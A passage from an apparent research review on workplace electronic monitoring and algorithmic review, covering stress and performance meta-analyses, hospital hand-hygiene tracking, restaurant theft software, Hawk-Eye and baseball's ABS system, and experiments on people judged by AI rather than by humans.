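| Appraisal, preventing losses or profit | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.17) | −0.04 (−0.12 to 0.05) |
| Administration or safety | 0.20 (0.03 to 0.36) | Not analysed |
| Helping workers develop | Too few samples | 0.00 (−0.17 to 0.17) |
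| None given | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.07) | 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10) |

Ravid and colleagues concluded that employers should communicate a clear purpose for monitoring, because monitoring without one brought no improvement in their results. But in Siegel and colleagues' results, people who received no explanation did slightly better than people who were monitored to maintain performance. The intervals overlap heavily, so neither ranking is reliable.

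The largest gain in the table is for administration and safety, a category that includes police body cameras. The desired behaviour may be easier to specify in these jobs than in jobs that depend on judgement, and employees may be more likely to agree that it is worth doing.

The figures on attitudes suggest that monitoring works better for coaching than for discipline, as managers often hear. In the draft, monitoring for appraisal, loss prevention or profit, which employers often link to rewards and punishments, was associated with worse attitudes (−0.20, interval −0.38 to −0.03). Monitoring for development was associated with better attitudes (0.20), but only three samples tested it and the interval ran from −0.26 to 0.61. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* also cites an earlier review by Ravid and colleagues for the view that monitoring damages job satisfaction more when employers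 use it for punishment. None of the draft's studies of developmental monitoring measured stress, so the finding that stress rises in every form of monitoring did not cover developmental monitoring, the form most likely to be an exception.

Siegel and colleagues found, surprisingly, that monitoring correlated much more strongly with stress when the system gave workers feedback (0.27, from 0.21 to 0.33) than when it did not (−0.02, from −0.15 to 0.11). Job satisfaction also fell further with feedback. They suggest that monitoring systems may give uninformative feedback, such as how much work people have already done.

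A simpler explanation is the study setting. All 11 stress samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from the field. Comparing feedback with no feedback is therefore almost the same as comparing field with laboratory, and cannot show that feedback itself is stressful. Other research is more favourable to feedback. Carroll (2006), an earlier meta-analysis of monitoring as a way of giving feedback, found that more monitoring went with better performance.

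The difficulty of the work may matter more than any of this. Kalischko and Riedl's (2021) review, *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, covers research published since 1987. Nine studies found that monitoring improved performance, four found that it worsened performance, and seven found no effect. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, so it is a poor guide to the average effect. But the review also lists seven studies in which monitoring had a less favourable effect on performance when tasks were difficult. Someone who is already concentrating hard has little effort to add, and worry about being watched can distract them. This is discouraging for anyone who plans to monitor people who oversee AI systems, because convincing AI mistakes are difficult to find.

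### Hand washing in hospitals

Monitoring has successfully improved hand hygiene in hospitals, but Siegel and colleagues excluded studies of it from their averages. They reasoned that handwashing, unlike most work, is a single, well-defined behaviour.

The largest of these studies, *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015), followed more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals. Its data came from a company whose radio-frequency system recorded whether caregivers cleaned their hands when they should, and covered more than 20 million such occasions over three and a half years. Caregivers in general comply less than half the time, so compliance had plenty of room to improve.

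The 71 hospital units in the study started monitoring at different times over three years, so Staats and colleagues could compare units that had just started with units that had not yet started. A national hygiene campaign, for example, would have affected both groups and could not be mistaken for an effect of monitoring. The study is therefore much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a survey, although the researchers did not assign the starting dates at random.

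KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018) reports that hand-washing compliance rose substantially after monitoring began, kept rising for nearly two years, and then gradually declined. After three years, it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring. The researchers calculated that at that rate, it would take ten years of decline to lose the whole gain. An employer who evaluated the system after six months would have underestimated its benefit, and one who evaluated it at the peak would have overestimated future compliance.

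The gains were larger in units where staff already had strong norms of hand washing. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of crowding out, in which control reduces motivation most among willing workers. Perhaps caregivers who believed in hand washing saw the system as help with something they often forgot. If so, monitoring acted partly as a reminder, which is useful even to people who don't need a threat to wash their hands.

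The results after monitoring ended fit crowding out better. When nine units stopped monitoring individual caregivers, the hospitals still recorded dispenser use, and Staats and colleagues found that compliance fell below its level before monitoring began. Caregivers may have come to wash their hands because of the badge and lost some of the habit of doing so for the patient's sake. They may also have concluded, when the badges were removed, that management no longer cared much about hand washing, just as the Haifa parents may have concluded that their centre was lenient.

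The finding about stopping monitoring is weaker than the one about starting it, because only nine units stopped and they presumably had reasons. A unit with new managers or a tight budget, for example, might drop monitoring and neglect hygiene at the same time. Even so, hospitals should not assume that a few years of monitoring will create a habit that lasts without it. Staats and colleagues conclude that monitoring needs "sustained managerial commitment".

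In a smaller study, *Pitfalls and Unexpected Benefits of an Electronic Hand Hygiene Monitoring System*, a hospital assigned 91 monitoring bracelets to staff, who disliked the system and rarely wore the bracelets after the second month. Human observers still recorded an average rise in hand hygiene compliance of 1.3 percentage points a month. Because staff rarely wore the bracelets, electronic recording is unlikely to explain the rise. Staff may have responded to the attention that the project drew to hygiene, or to the observers themselves. People's conduct can improve under a system they dislike, so employers cannot tell from a survey of attitudes whether monitoring has changed the work.

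### Theft in restaurants

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied what happened when five US restaurant chains installed software that detects patterns that suggest theft by servers, such as pocketing a customer's cash and then cancelling the sale. The software sends managers a weekly report naming the servers concerned. The data covered 392 restaurants in 38 states over about two years.

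As in the hospitals, the restaurants got the software on different dates. The vendor's installation team travelled from one area to another, so each restaurant's date depended on the team's route, not on how much its servers stole. Pierce and colleagues compared changes in restaurants that had the software with changes in those still waiting for it.

| Weekly outcome per restaurant | Change after installation |
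|---|---|
| Theft that the software could identify | Down $24 (22%) |
| Total revenue | Up $2,975 (about 7%) |
| Drink sales | Up $927 (about 10.5%) |

Weekly theft was $7 lower in the first month and $48 lower in the third. The drop came from servers who already worked there, so the restaurants did not need to replace dishonest staff to reduce theft. Tips, which averaged 14.8% of the bill, rose slightly, which suggests that service did not suffer and may have improved.

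The revenue gain is more than a hundred times the measured fall in theft. Pierce and colleagues propose that servers who could no longer steal safely made up the lost income by selling more and earning more tips. If so, the multitask argument applies here with a better result, because monitoring discouraged a harmful activity and servers moved their effort to a useful one that was not scored but that customers paid for. A support agent whose software scores her records has no such financial incentive to spend more time solving problems.

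But some of the extra revenue may be money that servers used to steal undetected. The software reported only the most blatant thefts, which averaged $108 a week per restaurant, and managers believed the real losses were much larger. If servers also stopped thefts that the software would have missed, recorded sales would rise without anyone working harder. In the published article, Pierce and colleagues also consider whether servers became more motivated because they thought the workplace was fairer, or because they felt more closely supervised in general. Total revenue is not enough to distinguish these explanations, although recovered theft alone does not easily explain the rise in tips.

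The vendor designed the alerts to report only theft so obvious that a server could not defend it. This probably helped, because it should have kept false flags rare. Flagging doubtful cases as well would have detected more theft, but it would also have flagged more servers who had not stolen.

Managers seem to have punished few of the servers they caught. Servers with a record of theft before installation were more likely to leave than their colleagues, but they seldom left within two weeks of an alert, so Pierce and colleagues infer that most resigned. Other servers worked an average of 2.25 more hours a week, perhaps because managers gave more shifts to people they trusted. Any servers who lost shifts as a result were also penalized, though less visibly than if they had been dismissed.

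The evidence of improvement in call centres is less certain. In *The Invisible Eye*, a study of electronic monitoring and job performance, workers had better call-quality scores when their assessments were closer together. The study followed workers over time, which is an advantage over a single survey. But the timing of assessments was not random, and supervisors may have had their own reasons for assessing some people more often.

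### How monitoring can harm workers

Monitoring harms workers most directly through the pace of work. If a scanner gives a warehouse worker the same number of seconds for a heavy box as for a light one, she can keep up only by lifting faster or resting less, and both make an injury more likely. The risk grows if she is measured against her colleagues' average and that average is rising. For workers like the clinic pharmacist Lannie Duong, the pressure is mental instead.

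Siegel and colleagues draw on Robert Karasek's theory that demanding work causes strain when workers have little freedom to decide how to deal with it. A nurse with a full ward can at least decide whom to see first, whereas a call-centre agent may have to follow a script. The theory also implies that monitored people might work harder for a while and then tire, in which case a short experiment would record the extra work but end before the fatigue appeared.

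In the 2020 draft, Ravid and colleagues found that people under more invasive monitoring felt less autonomous (r = −0.22, from −0.31 to −0.12). Comparing monitored with unmonitored people gave a less certain result (−0.12, from −0.33 to 0.10). The jobs themselves may explain part of any such correlation, because repetitive jobs that leave workers little freedom are also the easiest to monitor.

Job insecurity is another source of strain, and penalties contribute more to it than monitoring does. About a quarter of workers in the Californian survey feared losing their jobs over their pace or breaks. This fear can persist after work, even in workers who have never received a warning. Unclear rules probably make it worse, since workers who do not know what counts as a violation cannot be sure of avoiding one. Kalischko and Riedl list five studies in which fully informing workers about monitoring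 reduced its effect on stress.

It is harder to establish whether this strain makes people leave. The restaurant study shows that monitoring can change who leaves, and the departures in that study suited the employer. Researchers more often measure commitment, which is at best an early sign of whether people will stay. Kalischko and Riedl count nine findings of lower commitment under monitoring, four of no effect and one of higher commitment. The average in the 2020 draft is less clear (−0.10, from −0.37 to 0.18).

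In app-based work, software often assigns jobs, adjusts pay and scores performance, so pace, control and insecurity are hard to separate. In *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 workers in food delivery, ride hailing and last-mile logistics in Indian cities. They asked the workers how much the software constrained and monitored them, how well they thought they performed and how they felt. They also asked about supportive practices such as training, fair pay and clear feedback.

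Workers who reported more supportive practices also reported higher wellbeing, whatever the level of algorithmic control. The link between support and performance was weakest among workers who reported moderate control and stronger where control was light or heavy. Arunkumar and colleagues call this the "murky middle", where the software restricts workers enough to get in their way but they cannot work out what they are expected to do. They argue that motivated workers under heavy control with clear rules at least know how to succeed.

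This explanation is less certain than the pattern, because the questions about control mostly measured how intense the control was, not how clear it was. The workers also answered everything in one survey and rated their own performance. Arunkumar and colleagues used machine learning to adjust for differences in age, experience, platform and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that platforms with moderate control may attract people who differ in ways the survey did not record.

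Heavy control could still be harmful even though the link between support and wellbeing is steady across levels of control. Suppose support adds 10 points to a worker's wellbeing under either light or heavy control, but heavy control lowers everyone's wellbeing by 20. The link would look just as steady, yet a supported worker under heavy control would be worse off than an unsupported one under light control.

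## How machine review changes which errors people make

Like the parts inspector, people under review may change which errors they make without getting better at the task. Researchers can detect this change only if they know the right answer to every decision, and few employers have that information. Professional tennis and baseball nearly do, because cameras track the ball whether or not anyone disputes the umpire's call. Both sports have introduced algorithmic review, a system that checks a person's decision afterwards and can reverse it. Umpires in both sports seem to have moved their decision thresholds once a machine could overrule them, but there is less evidence that their sensitivity improved.

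### Hawk-Eye review in tennis

Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras to reconstruct a tennis ball's flight and estimate where it bounced. Its average error is 3.6 mm, compared with the ball's width of 67 mm. In March 2006, the top men's tour began letting players challenge line calls, and Hawk-Eye's reading was final. Players had a limited number of challenges and lost one only when the umpire was right.

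An umpire who wrongly calls a ball "in" lets the rally continue. If a challenge shows that the ball was out, the point goes to the player who should have had it. A wrong "out" call stops the rally. If a challenge shows that the ball was in, the players cannot resume the rally, so the umpire must either replay the point or award it to the challenger. Replaying the point can deprive a player of a winning shot, and awarding it can deprive the opponent of a chance to return the ball.

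The Spectator's *Will AI ruin tennis?* describes a disputed replay at Wimbledon, which replaced its line judges with cameras in 2025. The system was off for a few points in one match, and it made no call when Sonay Kartal hit a ball long. The umpire ordered a replay. A correct call would have won the game for Kartal's opponent, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, who complained that "they stole the game". According to City St George's' *you still cannot be serious!*, Wimbledon kept 80 former line judges as assistants who made no calls, and players did not seem to have a formal way to challenge the machine's calls. Wimbledon therefore no longer uses the review system that researchers have studied.

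In the first years of review, umpires faced no formal sanction when their calls were reversed, because the tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess them. Their penalty was being corrected in front of the players and the crowd. After a wrong "out" call, the umpire also had to make a ruling that one of the players was likely to resent.

A simple calculation shows how this could move an umpire's threshold. Suppose she thinks there is a chance p that the ball was out. A wrong "out" call costs her C_out in embarrassment and trouble, and a wrong "in" call costs her C_in. She risks (1 − p) × C_out by calling the ball out and p × C_in by calling it in, so she should call it out only when

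p > C_out ÷ (C_out + C_in)

If a wrong "out" call and a wrong "in" call are equally bad for an umpire, she calls "out" whenever she is more than 50% sure the ball was out. If a wrong "out" becomes twice as bad for her, she calls "out" only when she is more than 67% sure. She then calls more close balls "in", although she sees them no better than before.

*AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), an early version of the main study of Hawk-Eye review, estimated an increase of that size using a model in which umpires weigh the effort of concentrating against the consequences of being wrong. A later version, *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2025), lowered the estimate to 37%, which would put the threshold at 58%. An estimate that changes so much between versions depends heavily on the model, so the umpires' calls are better evidence.

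### How the umpires' mistakes changed

The November 2026 revision of the study covers 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008, 109 without review and 589 with it. Hawk-Eye recorded bounces for broadcasters before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could measure mistakes in both periods. They worked out the original calls from who won each point and from records of challenges.

| Where the ball landed | Change in mistakes under review (percentage points) | 95% interval |
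|---|---|---|
| Out, within 20 mm of the line | +8.6 | −0.1 to 16.3 |
| In, within 20 mm | −4.1 | −11.4 to 4.0 |
| In, 20 to 40 mm from the line | −7.7 | −13.6 to −1.3 |

Without review, umpires wrongly called "in" about 25% of the balls that landed up to 20 mm out. With review, that error rate was about a third higher. The changes in the first two rows could each be due to chance, but the evidence for a difference between the two sides of the line is stronger. The change just outside the line exceeded the average change in the two inside bands by 14.5 points, with an interval of 1.7 to 25.9.

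The study's counts for all balls within 100 mm of the line give a rough estimate of the umpires' sensitivity (d′), calculated with the same formula as for the parts inspector. Without review, umpires called "out" on 87.6% of the balls that were out and 15.1% of those that were in, for a d′ of 2.19. With review, they did so on 86.8% and 11.8%, for a d′ of 2.30. This rise is small enough that it could be due to chance.

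The change also looks more favourable in the counts. Without review, umpires made 8.3 wrong "out" calls and 5.6 wrong "in" calls per 100 close balls. With review, they made 6.3 and 6.2. Their lean towards "out", which fits research on how people perceive moving objects, almost disappeared under review. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

The finding on the overall mistake rate changed most between versions of the study. The 2024 version reported that umpires made fewer mistakes after review began, and *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (Hoak, 2024) put the fall at 8%. The revision reports a fall of about the same size, 1.1 percentage points, but it is not statistically significant once the researchers allow for differences between matches. It is safer to conclude that umpires did not get noticeably worse. That still matters,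 because an umpire who knows a machine will catch her mistakes has a reason to concentrate less.

After review began, umpires' error rate on serves within 20 mm of the line rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32%. On other shots within 100 mm, it fell by 2.3 points, from about 14%, though that result only approaches statistical significance. Serves are faster, averaging about 150 km/h compared with 83 km/h for other shots, but umpires know when a serve is coming and roughly where it will land. Even when the researchers compared the slowest serves with the fastest other shots, umpires made fewer mistakes on the serves.

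Hoak relays a plausible explanation. Umpires were already watching serves as closely as they could, so the threat of a reversal could only change their threshold. During rallies they had attention to spare, and some may have started using it. If so, a penalty can improve sensitivity only where people are not already doing their best. But the researchers could not observe effort, so this remains a guess.

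Umpires also adjusted their calls during a match. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, they called more of the later close balls "in", and after it reversed an "in" call, they called fewer "in". The response to each additional reversal was 8.9 points larger after a wrong "out" (p = 0.032). Players choose which calls to challenge, so these comparisons are not an experiment. The researchers therefore also compared reversals with challenges that the umpire won. Umpires still moved further after reversals, by 11.5 points towards "in" after a wrong "out" (p = 0.004) and 6.7 points towards "out" after a wrong "in" (p = 0.078), but the difference between these two responses could easily be chance. This is fairly good evidence that umpires avoid repeating a mistake that Hawk-Eye has just exposed, but weaker evidence that they respond more strongly to a wrong "out".

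Players got 33.8% of wrong "in" calls reversed, but only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls. If umpires had wanted only to minimize reversals, they should have called more balls "out". Instead, they called more balls "in". Perhaps they cared more about avoiding awkward reversals than about the total number. They may also have preferred the mistake that Hawk-Eye was more likely to correct.

### Other explanations for the shift

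The tour did not assign review to tournaments at random. Nearly all the tournaments without it took place earlier, so any other change around 2006 that favoured "in" calls would look like an effect of Hawk-Eye. A leading official told the researchers that umpires had no instructions to call more balls "in", and that their training, assessment and positions on court stayed the same. But the data did not name the umpires, so the researchers could not follow individuals between periods.

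Most of the statistical checks left the result almost unchanged. Controlling for ball speed, score, round and tournament level changed the rise in wrong "in" calls only from 8.5 to 8.6 points. Also controlling for the players' identities reduced the difference between the two sides of the line from 14.5 to 13.6 points.

The strictest check used only tournaments that appeared both with and without review. The contrast fell to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.15), but less certainty was expected with only 17 tournament editions instead of 35. Leaving out each tournament in turn gave estimates between 7.7 and 12.5, so no single event produced the result. The direction of the shift seems fairly reliable, but its size does not.

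Clay courts had no Hawk-Eye review in those years, but the researchers did not use them as a comparison group. Umpires on clay could already review and change a call by inspecting the mark left by the ball, so clay was not free of review.

The shift also looks larger in early rounds than from the quarter-finals on, when organisers can choose the best umpires, though Almog and colleagues did not formally test the difference. They point to research on radiologists, in which less skilled doctors were more likely to diagnose pneumonia in healthy patients because missing a real case is worse. People who are often unsure may have more reason to choose the safer mistake.

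### What review is worth when people respond to it

An employer might estimate the value of a review system by applying it to the mistakes people make now. Almog and colleagues call this the engineering benchmark and compare it with a calculation that includes how umpires respond to being reviewed. The figures are for 100 balls landing within 100 mm of the line, and some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

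| Per 100 close balls | Wrong "in" | Wrong "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umpires' mistakes without review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.88 |
| Left after review, if umpires had not changed | 3.71 | 6.49 | 10.20 |
| Umpires' mistakes with review | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.47 |
| Left after review, with the umpires' response | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

Applying the correction rates of 33.8% and 21.6% to the first row leaves 10.20 mistakes per 100 calls (second row), so the reduction under the engineering benchmark is 3.68. Applying the same rates to the mistakes that umpires made under review leaves 9.02 (fourth row), so the full reduction is 4.86. If all mistakes are equally harmful and correcting them has no drawbacks, the benefit of review is about a third larger than the benchmark.

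That conclusion can reverse when the two kinds of error aren't equally harmful. Compared with the benchmark, the umpires' response leaves 1.57 fewer wrong "out" calls but 0.39 more wrong "in" calls, a ratio of about four to one. If a wrong "in" call harms the organisation more than about four times as much as a wrong "out" call, the response makes review less valuable, even though fewer mistakes remain.

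The researchers illustrate this with Hawk-Eye's reported price in 2007, which was up to $50,000 per court per week. At the top price and 625 close calls a week, the system costs $8,000 per 100 calls. If an uncorrected wrong "out" costs the organisation $400 and an uncorrected wrong "in" costs $4,000, the engineering benchmark, which leaves out how umpires respond to the system, puts the savings at about $8,290 per 100 calls, so the organisation should buy it. Including that response reduces the savings to about $7,360, which is less than the price, so the organisation should not buy it.

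In another of the study's examples, correcting a mistake is as bad as leaving it alone. Review then helps only if it leads umpires to make fewer mistakes in the first place. This may be plausible for a wrong "out" call, since replaying the point can leave one of the players just as aggrieved.

These calculations use raw counts. The raw fall of 1.4 initial mistakes per 100 calls becomes smaller and uncertain after adjustment, so the figure of 4.86 is less reliable than 3.68. Whatever the exact figures, any employer who tests a review system on decisions made before anyone expected review could misjudge its value in the same way.

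### The strike zone in baseball

In baseball, when a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire behind home plate calls it a strike if it passed through an area called the strike zone and a ball if it did not. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. In 2026, Major League Baseball introduced the Automated Ball-Strike System, or ABS. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call immediately, and the machine's ruling is final. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire's call was right.

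In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,114,256 calls from 2015 to August 2026 and 8,447 challenges from the 2026 season. Players won 53.6% of the challenges. *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reports almost the same share for the full season. Players mostly challenge calls they think are wrong, so this share is not the umpires' error rate.

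To separate threshold from sensitivity, Lee and colleagues fitted a curve to the calls near each edge of the zone:

chance of a strike call = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(d + α) ÷ σ))

Here d is the pitch's distance inside the machine's zone, in inches. The umpires' boundary, where a pitch has a 50% chance of being called a strike, lies α inches outside that zone. The width σ measures how gradually their calls change from ball to strike, so a smaller σ means greater sensitivity. The researchers estimated α and σ for every season and extended the trend from 2015–2025 to predict 2026.

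The boundary moved further inwards than the trend predicted, towards the machine's zone, except at the top edge. The width stayed on trend. Umpires had changed what they called a strike, but they were no better at telling pitches apart than the trend would suggest. The error rates for pitches within three inches of an edge show the consequences:

| Pitch | Outside the zone, called a strike: 2015–25 | 2026 | Inside the zone, called a ball: 2015–25 | 2026 |
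|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% | 25.0% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Curveball | 43.5% | 29.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Changeup | 40.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

Umpires made far fewer mistaken strike calls across all six pitch types in the study. They made more mistaken ball calls on changeups, as one would expect when a threshold moves, but total errors still fell because the old boundary had been far outside the machine's zone.

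These results are hard to interpret because the definition of the strike zone changed when review began. The rulebook describes a three-dimensional zone above home plate, while the machine uses a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, with its height scaled to the batter's. Lee and colleagues measured every season against the 2026 zone and adjusted for the earlier definitions, but all umpires got the new zone and the challenges together. Nobody can tell how much of the change came from umpires avoiding reversals and how much came from applying the new zone. Some of the earlier "errors" were also judged against a zone that umpires had not yet been asked to use.

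A new definition of an error can change the measured error rate even if every call stays the same. Umpire Scorecards, the website that published *Automated Balls and Strikes*, rates umpires' accuracy and switched to the machine's strike zone in 2026. Its early analysis suggested that removing the old measure's tolerance for doubtful pitches would count about 1.5 more calls in every 100 as wrong.

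Individual reversals had mostly short-lived effects. When the machine changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's boundary moved outwards at that edge for the rest of the game, compared with games in which a similar call was challenged and upheld (p = 0.014). When the machine changed a strike to a ball, the boundary seemed to move inwards, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.145). The other edges showed no clear change. The researchers could detect neither response by the start of the umpire's next game, though they could not rule out small ones. The shift over the whole season is therefore unlikely to be just the sum of responses to single reversals. Umpires may have adjusted mainly because they knew the new zone and expected challenges.

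Umpires adjusted their calls to the stakes long before challenges existed. In *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, Green and Daniels analysed over a million pitches from 2009 to 2011 and found that umpires were less willing to call a strike when the batter already had two. In the corners of the zone, the chance fell by as much as 19 percentage points. Lee and colleagues found that the zone still shrank and grew with the count in 2026. However, differences between star batters and others narrowed. Before 2026, batters with more All-Star selections generally got a smaller zone, which favours the batter. Review may have reduced this advantage, which would be a gain in fairness that an overall error rate would not show.

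Correcting a call is less awkward in baseball than in tennis. The batter has not swung at the pitch under review, so reversing the call in either direction usually just changes the count. This may be why baseball umpires moved towards the machine's strike zone instead of favouring whichever call was easier to undo.

Players left many wrong calls unchallenged, so the machine never reviewed them. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, batters challenged only about 19% to 30% of the time, and pitchers and catchers about 31% to 65%. Players cannot see the exact position of the pitch, and their challenges depended more on the evidence they had than on the true size of the error. Skill at challenging also varied. Blum reports one estimate that the Cincinnati Reds gained 16.8 runs from challenges over the season, while Cleveland lost 13.4. Umpires therefore got feedback on only some of their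 mistakes, and which ones depended on who noticed them.

### Work where the truth is disputed or hidden

Almog and colleagues expect their results to apply best where the reviewing algorithm is highly accurate when it intervenes, as with Hawk-Eye in tennis, whose calls umpires could hardly dispute. A call-centre agent can reasonably dispute software that marks her as unfriendly, and she may ignore or resent the mark instead of changing how she works.

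Tallarita (2026) argues in *Calling Balls and Strikes* that baseball umpires interpret the strike zone, guided by shared practices and unwritten principles as well as by rules. On that view, the umpires who moved towards the machine's zone replaced one interpretation with another. Similarly, staff who increasingly agree with reviewing software may have become more accurate, or they may only have learned to match the software's judgements. To find out, their employer would need to have the work assessed independently of the software.

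Errors that nobody discovers are a more serious problem. In an interview with Hoak, Almog gives the example of a judge who releases a defendant before trial and an algorithm that overrules the decision because the defendant seems too dangerous. Judges might release fewer people to avoid being overruled. But if a judge detains someone who would have caused no harm, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. Known mistakes would then fall while more people were jailed needlessly.

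The formula for the umpire's threshold shows how strong this pull can be. Suppose a claims handler faces the same penalty for every mistake her employer discovers. The employer's AI catches half of the invalid claims she pays, but only 5% of her wrong refusals are discovered, because few customers appeal. If she cared only about the penalty, she would pay a claim only when she was more than 91% sure it was valid (0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.05)). A human overseer who expects a penalty mainly for wrong overrides has a similar reason to accept AI output she doubts.

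Real workers would probably not go that far. The tennis umpires made more of the kind of mistake that players more often got reversed, so they cared about more than the chance of being caught. A claims handler may also care about treating customers fairly. But she would get much less feedback than umpires do, so she might not notice how far her threshold had moved.

The visibility of corrections could also matter. Umpires showed no clear sign of relying on Hawk-Eye to do their job, but they faced correction in front of a stadium crowd. A clerk whose mistakes are fixed privately by software has less to be embarrassed about and more reason to leave the checking to it. If clerks who hate being corrected quit, a study of the remaining staff would understate how much people mind it. The tennis study also couldn't show whether umpires would have responded the same way to a colleague reviewing video,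 because every reversal came from the machine.

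## Being judged by an AI compared with being judged by a person

Most research on electronic monitoring, like the tennis study, compares monitored people with unmonitored ones, so it cannot show whether they respond to the machine or simply to being judged. To isolate the effect of an AI judge, researchers have to keep the task and the reward the same and change only the judge. In the experiments that come closest to this, people write and present themselves differently for an AI, and some make less effort. In several other settings, the AI did little or no measurable harm.

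### Captions for ChatGPT or for a graduate student

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog and colleagues paid 208 people in the US to describe 20 photographs of everyday scenes in 150 to 400 characters each. The researchers told 105 participants that ChatGPT would grade their captions and 103 that a graduate student would. Neither group knew about the other. Both graders judged captions on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were. Everyone received $8, plus $1 for each caption their grader ranked in the top 30% for that photograph.

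This bonus rule removes one possible explanation, that people relaxed because they expected a lenient grader. They could have done so if every caption above a fixed grade had won a dollar, but the same share of captions won under either grader, so leniency made no difference to anyone's chances.

Afterwards, ChatGPT and three graduate students each graded all the captions, whichever grader the writer had expected.

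| Average per caption | Written for a person | Written for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Time | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Share with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's grade (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Students' grade (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who typed their captions spent about as long on them under either judge, so the AI judge doesn't seem to have made people hurry. The nine-second gap arose because the ChatGPT group pasted more often, and typing took nearly three times as long as pasting. The AI judge may have led more people to get help, but pasting is only a rough sign of that, since someone could also write their own caption elsewhere and paste it in.

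The pasting result depends on a small number of people. Twenty-six participants pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, and they must have produced about three quarters of all the pasted captions. The groups differ by about 210 pasted captions, which is as many as ten or eleven such people would produce. If chance put a few more habitual pasters in the ChatGPT group, that could explain part of the doubling.

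### Whether the captions got worse

ChatGPT gave lower grades to captions written for ChatGPT than to captions written for a person, while the students slightly preferred the ones written for ChatGPT. One reason for the students' preference is that they gave higher grades to pasted captions, which were more common among those written for ChatGPT. When Almog and colleagues looked at pasted and typed captions separately, the students' grades no longer differed significantly between the two groups, but ChatGPT still gave higher grades to the captions written for a person.

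Longer captions also tended to score higher, by about 1 point per 100 characters from the students and 0.5 from ChatGPT. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer than those written for a person, which would account for about 0.22 points from the students and 0.11 from ChatGPT. After subtracting these amounts, the students' scores for the captions written for ChatGPT go from 0.10 points higher to about 0.12 lower, and ChatGPT's go from 0.27 lower to about 0.38 lower. In the full analysis, captions of equal length were 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation worse when written for the AI judge, depending on who graded them and how.

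Adjusting for length is reasonable if longer captions impress graders without being more useful. But it is questionable here because the choice of judge changed the length. Suppose half the writers are thorough and half are hasty. For a human judge, the thorough writers write 250 characters and get 6 points, while the hasty ones write 210 and get 4. For an AI judge, the thorough writers do the same, but the hasty ones add 40 characters of padding and still get 4. No writer's grade has changed, but the average for captions of 250 characters has fallen from 6 to 5. Padding can therefore lower the measured quality at equal length even if everyone describes the photographs as well as before.

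The unadjusted grades are more relevant to an archive that wants detailed captions for its search tool. According to the students' unadjusted grades, it would lose no quality by using an AI judge. The adjusted grades are more relevant to a publisher with little space. Either might accept some loss of quality to save money, since grading all the captions cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with the students.

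The researchers allowed for each person having written 20 captions when they calculated the adjusted result. Their tests of the unadjusted grades appear to treat every caption as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

### What people show an AI assessor

People also change what they emphasise about themselves. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applications for jobs or college places. In one, 1,789 people competed for a place in a research pool by ranking eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive. Some expected an algorithm to assess their ranking, and others expected a person to do it.

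The ranks of the four analytical attributes sum to 10 if they take the top four places, 26 if they take the bottom four, and 18 for an even mix. The median sum was 18 for a human assessor and 16 for the algorithm, a modest shift equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places.

In another study, some people described their approach to tasks with no assessor in mind. They averaged 5.42 for analytical thinking on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. People adjusted their answers for either assessor, but more than twice as much for the AI. Goergen and colleagues calculate that if an employer required a score above 6, 27% of participants would qualify only under AI assessment. Some of them might have answered differently on another day anyway, so the AI may not account for the whole 27%.

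Employers sometimes tell applicants that an AI does the early screening but a person makes the final decision. In a test of this arrangement, human involvement reduced the shift seen with AI alone but did not remove it. Applicants' median rank sum was 19, compared with 18 for AI alone and 20 for a person alone.

These studies measured how people described themselves, not how well they worked, but the same habit could affect work that people have to justify in writing. A claims handler who expects an AI to reward analysis might record the figures behind her decision but not her impression that the claimant's story sounded rehearsed.

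### Less effort and more resistance

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, tested how an AI supervisor affected students in video calls. Groups of students thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. The feed was actually an account the researchers had created. After three minutes, the supervisor told every group they had too few ideas. Each student then had five minutes alone to list attractions.

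Students under the supposed AI listed 6.07 attractions on average, compared with 8.37 under the assistant. When asked for feedback on the study, about 31% of the AI group criticised the surveillance, compared with 7% of the assistant group. But the assistant had delivered the message in person, while the AI's message was in writing. In a second experiment, both messages were in writing and both supervisors stayed in the call throughout. The averages were then 6.18 under the AI and 7.74 under the assistant, a smaller but still significant difference.

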